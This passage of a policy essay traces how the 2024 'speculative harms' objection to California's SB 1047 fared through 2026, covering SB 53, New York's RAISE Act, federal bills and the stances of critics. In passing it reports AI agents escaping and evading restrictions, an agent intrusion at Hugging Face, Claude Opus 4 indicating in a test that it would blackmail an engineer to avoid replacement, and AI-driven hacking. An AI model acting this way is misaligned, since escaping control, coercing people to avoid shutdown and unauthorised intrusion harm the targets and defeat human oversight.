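| Biological weapons | Strong on computer-based tasks; no significant help to beginners in the laboratory from mid-2025 models | Five cases of suspicious research at Anthropic, with unclear aims | None |
| Cyberattacks | OpenAI's models solved 78% of a difficult set of hacking tasks | Many, by criminals and suspected state spies | Stolen data and extortion |
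| AI acting on its own | Agents evade restrictions and work together | Unauthorised escapes in July and September 2026 | Intrusion at Hugging Face, with limited data taken |

As of late 2026, no reported event appears to have met SB 1047's definition of a critical harm, so critics who said in 2024 that these disasters had not happened could still say so.

The claim that the harms *cannot* happen has held up much worse. Casado thought that language models could not produce anything truly new. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents found security flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Casado had also asked for an example of a new type of attack to match the Morris worm. The breach at Hugging Face did far less damage, but it was at least as new. Unlike the worm, which was meant to spread, OpenAI's agents were not meant to attack anyone outside the test.

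The sponsors' forecast was better. In 2024 they thought models trained in the next couple of years might have dangerous capabilities. They were right about cyberattacks, but it is still uncertain whether they were right about biology.

The demand for evidence of marginal risk remains reasonable for biological weapons. A proper trial came out in February 2026, and its results supported waiting to legislate, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models. But by September 2026 there was good evidence of the danger from cyberattacks, which SB 1047 had put under the same definition as biological weapons.

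Critics who said nobody could measure these dangers were partly right. Researchers now have methods that hardly existed in 2024, including trials with hundreds of teams. But Anthropic is unsure which side of its own threshold its models fall on, and OpenAI's pre-release tests missed failures that came to light through incidents after release. This strengthens the case for reporting incidents more than the case for relying on tests.

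The July breach also counts against Ng's principle that the law should regulate applications, because the model mainly responsible had no application and no customers at the time. On the other hand, the criminals and spies in Anthropic's report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its more powerful ones, which had stronger safeguards against hacking. That gives some support to Newsom's complaint that a law aimed at the largest models would create a false sense of security.

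The absence of a catastrophe is only weak evidence that the risk is low. The legislator in the invented example thought the yearly chance of a major attack was equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. Two years would pass without an attack 81 percent of the time if the yearly chance were 10 percent, and almost always if it were 0.1 percent. After two such years, she should lower her probability that the 10 percent figure is right from 50 percent to about 45 percent.

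## What became of the objection after the veto

California had already legislated by the time the most serious incidents came in 2026. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, still dealt with weapons, cyberattacks and AI that escapes control. *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025), a Vox article reposted by QOSHE, described these as disasters that "have not yet occurred". Anyone who had called SB 1047 science fiction had the same reason to say it of SB 53, but hardly any of the organised opponents did.

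### A transparency law and its coalition

SB 53 relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports instead of a duty of care and a ban on release. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Sen. Scott Wiener's office, stresses that the law creates no new liability for harms caused by AI. Wiener called SB 53 a "transparency bill", according to Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026).

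The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks. They can go to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe that their company's work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the disclosure rules. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a late amendment removed this protection for contractors, so it doesn't cover outside testers. Companies may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from their models, though the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. From January 2027 the state must publish anonymized yearly summaries of the incident and whistleblower reports it receives. Much of this fits the position of critics who wanted evidence before regulation.

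The committee listed more than 50 supporters of SB 53, including labour unions, parents' groups, the University of California and TechEquity, which had lobbied for the bill against AI discrimination a year earlier. Anthropic, which had been cautious about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 and wrote that it would "formalize practices" that leading companies already followed. The Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm was no longer a sponsor, which made it harder to tie the bill to fears of extinction, but the supporters still included the Existential Risk Observatory and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

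Five business groups opposed the bill outright, and four more opposed it unless the Legislature amended it. The committee's list doesn't name Google, Meta, OpenAI, a16z or Y Combinator, although some of them belong to trade groups on the list. After Newsom signed the bill, Meta called it a positive step. DeepLearning.AI's *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* reports that OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued for "clear, nationwide rules" instead of state ones.

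The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and a third trade group complained in a joint letter that SB 53 covered too few companies. By exempting smaller developers from its main duties, they wrote, the bill failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". The complaint is hard to take entirely at face value, because a bill that covered every developer would have been harder to pass, and in 2024 much of the industry had complained that SB 1047 would catch startups. Still, having acknowledged these risks in writing, the groups would find it harder to call them imaginary the next year.

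The same letter contained a milder version of the objection. The three groups called the whistleblower clause "inherently subjective" because researchers may disagree about what counts as a danger. This reasonable objection grew out of the 2024 complaint that nobody could measure these harms.

The committee that had approved an earlier version of the bill 10–0 now used the word "speculative" itself. Its staff distinguished harms AI had already done, such as deepfakes and bias, from "more speculative risks" such as loss of control. But they didn't conclude that the Legislature should wait, and they quoted an international report led by Bengio on the dangers of both acting early and waiting.

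### Why Newsom signed this one

The Legislature had passed SB 1047 comfortably too, but the industry fought SB 53 less and Newsom signed it. There are at least four possible reasons: SB 53's weaker duties, the report of Newsom's working group, new evidence and changed politics.

New York offers a rough test of the first explanation, that companies had mainly been fighting the duties. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the Legislature passed in June 2025, defined the risks much as SB 53 did. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that its fines were far higher, at up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December, after legislators agreed to changes that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. The final law still covered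 catastrophic risks but carried smaller penalties, which is consistent with that explanation. One governor's negotiations are weak evidence, though, and Hochul may simply have wanted to match California.

The working group's report let Newsom sign SB 53 without seeming to reverse himself. The three trade groups quoted the report repeatedly against the bill, in their arguments about the exemption for smaller developers and the danger of disclosing security flaws. They were now arguing about which bill would best follow the experts' advice, and the experts had already accepted that the risks deserved a law.

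New evidence explains less than supporters might like. The committee's staff cited some recent tests, including one in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 indicated that it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, but several of their examples were older than SB 1047. In 2022, researchers altered a drug-design system to reward toxicity, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. In a classroom exercise at MIT the next year, students using chatbots identified four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Legislators and Newsom could have read about both before the vote and veto in 2024. The breach at Hugging Face, which would have been much better evidence, came the summer after Newsom signed SB 53.

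The politics had changed more. In 2024, Lofgren and others could tell California to leave the subject to Congress. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill, with no federal safety rules to replace those laws. More than 30 California legislators from both parties protested, according to the California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. A Democratic governor then had little reason to defer to Washington. This probably made Newsom more willing to sign, but it has no bearing on whether the dangers were real.

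Weaker duties seem to be the most important of the four factors, because they explain the industry's behaviour in both states. The report and the fight with Washington mattered mostly for Newsom.

### Where the 2024 critics stand

Andrew Ng and a16z continued to argue that the law should regulate uses of AI, but said less about science fiction. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, said of the new law, SB 53, that states should "target harmful uses" and not tell technologists how to build. Ng's newsletter described SB 53 as better than SB 1047 but criticized it for repeating "a major mistake" by regulating models instead of applications.

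Wiener's office cited Fei-Fei Li's role in the working group when it promoted SB 53, but she doesn't appear to have endorsed or opposed the bill. Y Combinator does not seem to have joined the public argument over it either.

Of the eight members of Congress who asked Newsom for a veto, Anna Eshoo and Tony Cárdenas left office in January 2025. Lofgren has apparently not said whether she still considers the evidence thin, and it is unclear whether Peters, Bera, Barragán and Correa have changed their minds.

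Ro Khanna has changed his view of AI's risks. His statement against SB 1047, which survives in Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps*, accepted the need for AI legislation and named misinformation, deepfakes and inequality as the risks to address. A year later, he was still stressing jobs and "economic divides" in Axios' *4 spicy quotes from Rep. Ro Khanna on the rise of AI* (2025). In September 2026, he told CNBC, "There's actually a civilizational extinction risk" (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

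Khanna was announcing a bill far stricter than the one he had opposed. His Human Control Over AI Act would:

- ban models that improve themselves, or that change their own shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves;
- require a federal licence to train or deploy a frontier model;
- place independent auditors inside every leading laboratory;
- make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards or kill switches;
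- require extensive liability insurance before a company releases a model.

Wiener had refused to include licensing in SB 1047. Khanna said he had drawn on talks with safety nonprofits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose warnings of extinction were what many critics in 2024 meant when they spoke of ideology.

The incidents of 2026 were a good reason to change one's mind about loss of control, but they are much weaker evidence about extinction. The complaint about hypothetical existential risks that Khanna signed in 2024 applies more to his own bill than it did to Wiener's.

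### The charge in Washington

The accusation of scaremongering reached the federal government. Sriram Krishnan, on whose podcast Casado had made his case against SB 1047, became a White House adviser on AI. So did the investor David Sacks, who wrote on social media in August 2025 that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He said that under those narratives the leading model should have improved itself and left the others far behind, but that the best models were performing about equally well. In October he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into passing rules that would help it against its competitors.

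LeCun made a similar accusation in November 2025, after Senator Chris Murphy responded with alarm to Anthropic's account of a spying campaign in which its model did most of the hacking. LeCun told Murphy that people were using "dubious studies" to scare everyone so that regulation would destroy open models. Some doubt was fair at the time, because the public depended largely on Anthropic's own account. That doubt is harder to justify after a year of further attacks and OpenAI's admission that its agents broke into Hugging Face.

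Sacks's forecast has held up in part, since the leading companies' public models are still close in capability. But many people read a METR report published in November 2026 as evidence that Anthropic's AI was contributing meaningfully to its own improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Wiener, elected to Pelosi's San Francisco seat, vows quick push* (2026). Sacks had dismissed self-improvement more clearly than any other part of the "doomer" story.

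Opponents of state AI laws relied mainly on a different argument, that companies could not cope with a patchwork of rules. President Trump made it in a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* reports that Wiener called the administration's position "outrageous". Leading the Future, a campaign group, had started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. It also cited the patchwork when it announced that it would spend against Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

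Unlike the speculative-harm objection, this argument works whether or not the dangers are real. Its drawback for those who use it is that replacing the state laws requires a national one, and the members of Congress who tried to write one focused on catastrophe.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill that would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the draft would also make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

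Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with Trahan among the cosponsors, and said it would "protect Americans from catastrophic risk". According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill provides for independent audits, which California's legislators had dropped from SB 53.

### From "kill switch" to slowdown

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, named a bill the AI Kill Switch Act, using the critics' phrase for SB 1047's shutdown requirement. The bill would let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown. A news report on Lieu's office website lists possible triggers, including ten deaths, $100 million in damage (a fifth of SB 1047's figure), or a model's attempt to evade a shutdown order.

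In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban on state AI laws in 2025, was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar and John Thune by September 2026. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people familiar with the talks, the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had largely prompted the effort. By Casado's standard, the resignation should not have counted for much, because it was testimony rather than measurement. Roll Call reported that month in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that Trump still opposed regulation and Congress was far from agreement.

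The heads of the laboratories changed the argument further. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk backed the call. Altman's and Hassabis's companies had opposed SB 1047, which would have required much less. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

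Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because a leading company can gain from rules that make it harder for others to catch up. But Anthropic would also lose time if it had to wait before using a new model for research. And the accusation is about who would profit, but a company can profit from a rule against a real danger, as seat belt makers do.

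Calling these dangers science fiction had also become riskier for a politician. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, 73 percent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026). The figure includes people who were only somewhat concerned, and most respondents have no special knowledge of AI, so it is no better evidence of danger than the signatures on the 2023 extinction statement. But it helps explain why members of both parties now talk about loss of control.

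### Wiener goes to Congress

Wiener ran in 2026 for the San Francisco seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. In preliminary results from the June primary, he took 41 percent, ahead of Connie Chan, a city supervisor, with about 29 percent, and Saikat Chakrabarti, with nearly 15 percent (Rodríguez, 2026, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). In November he beat Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*).

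This time, Wiener's opponents accused him of being too close to the AI industry. Chakrabarti alleged that he would work for AI lobbyists, according to New India Abroad. Newsroom America notes that Wiener received more than $3 million in support from Public First Action, a group that favours regulation and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Wiener replied that the group backed him because he was the first lawmaker to introduce and pass AI regulation.

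The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of SB 1047. Wiener was at least as well known for his housing laws, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. It also found that the industry's campaign groups did poorly nationwide.

Scott Wiener's campaign platform described the dangers much as he had in 2024, but after the election he went further. At an Axios event on 3 December, he called self-improving AI "the definition of loss of control" (Lotz, 2026, *Rep-elect Wiener urges "very strong action" on AI in new Congress*). He wanted Congress to block it until strong safeguards exist, if they ever do, and to cap the computing power companies use for research, development and training.

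Critics who feared in 2024 that SB 1047 was a first step can fairly point to Wiener's support for a cap on computing power. A cap would restrict AI development itself, and he had proposed nothing like it when he was asking startups to trust him. But Khanna opposed SB 1047 and now wants an equally drastic law, so supporting the bill was hardly a necessary step toward that position. Wiener says that the METR report alarmed him, and his demands did become much stronger after it came out. He also has less power to act on them than he had in Sacramento because, as Pho (2026) notes in *Scott Wiener was the AI-safety world's congressional pick*, a new member of the House can do little without its leaders.
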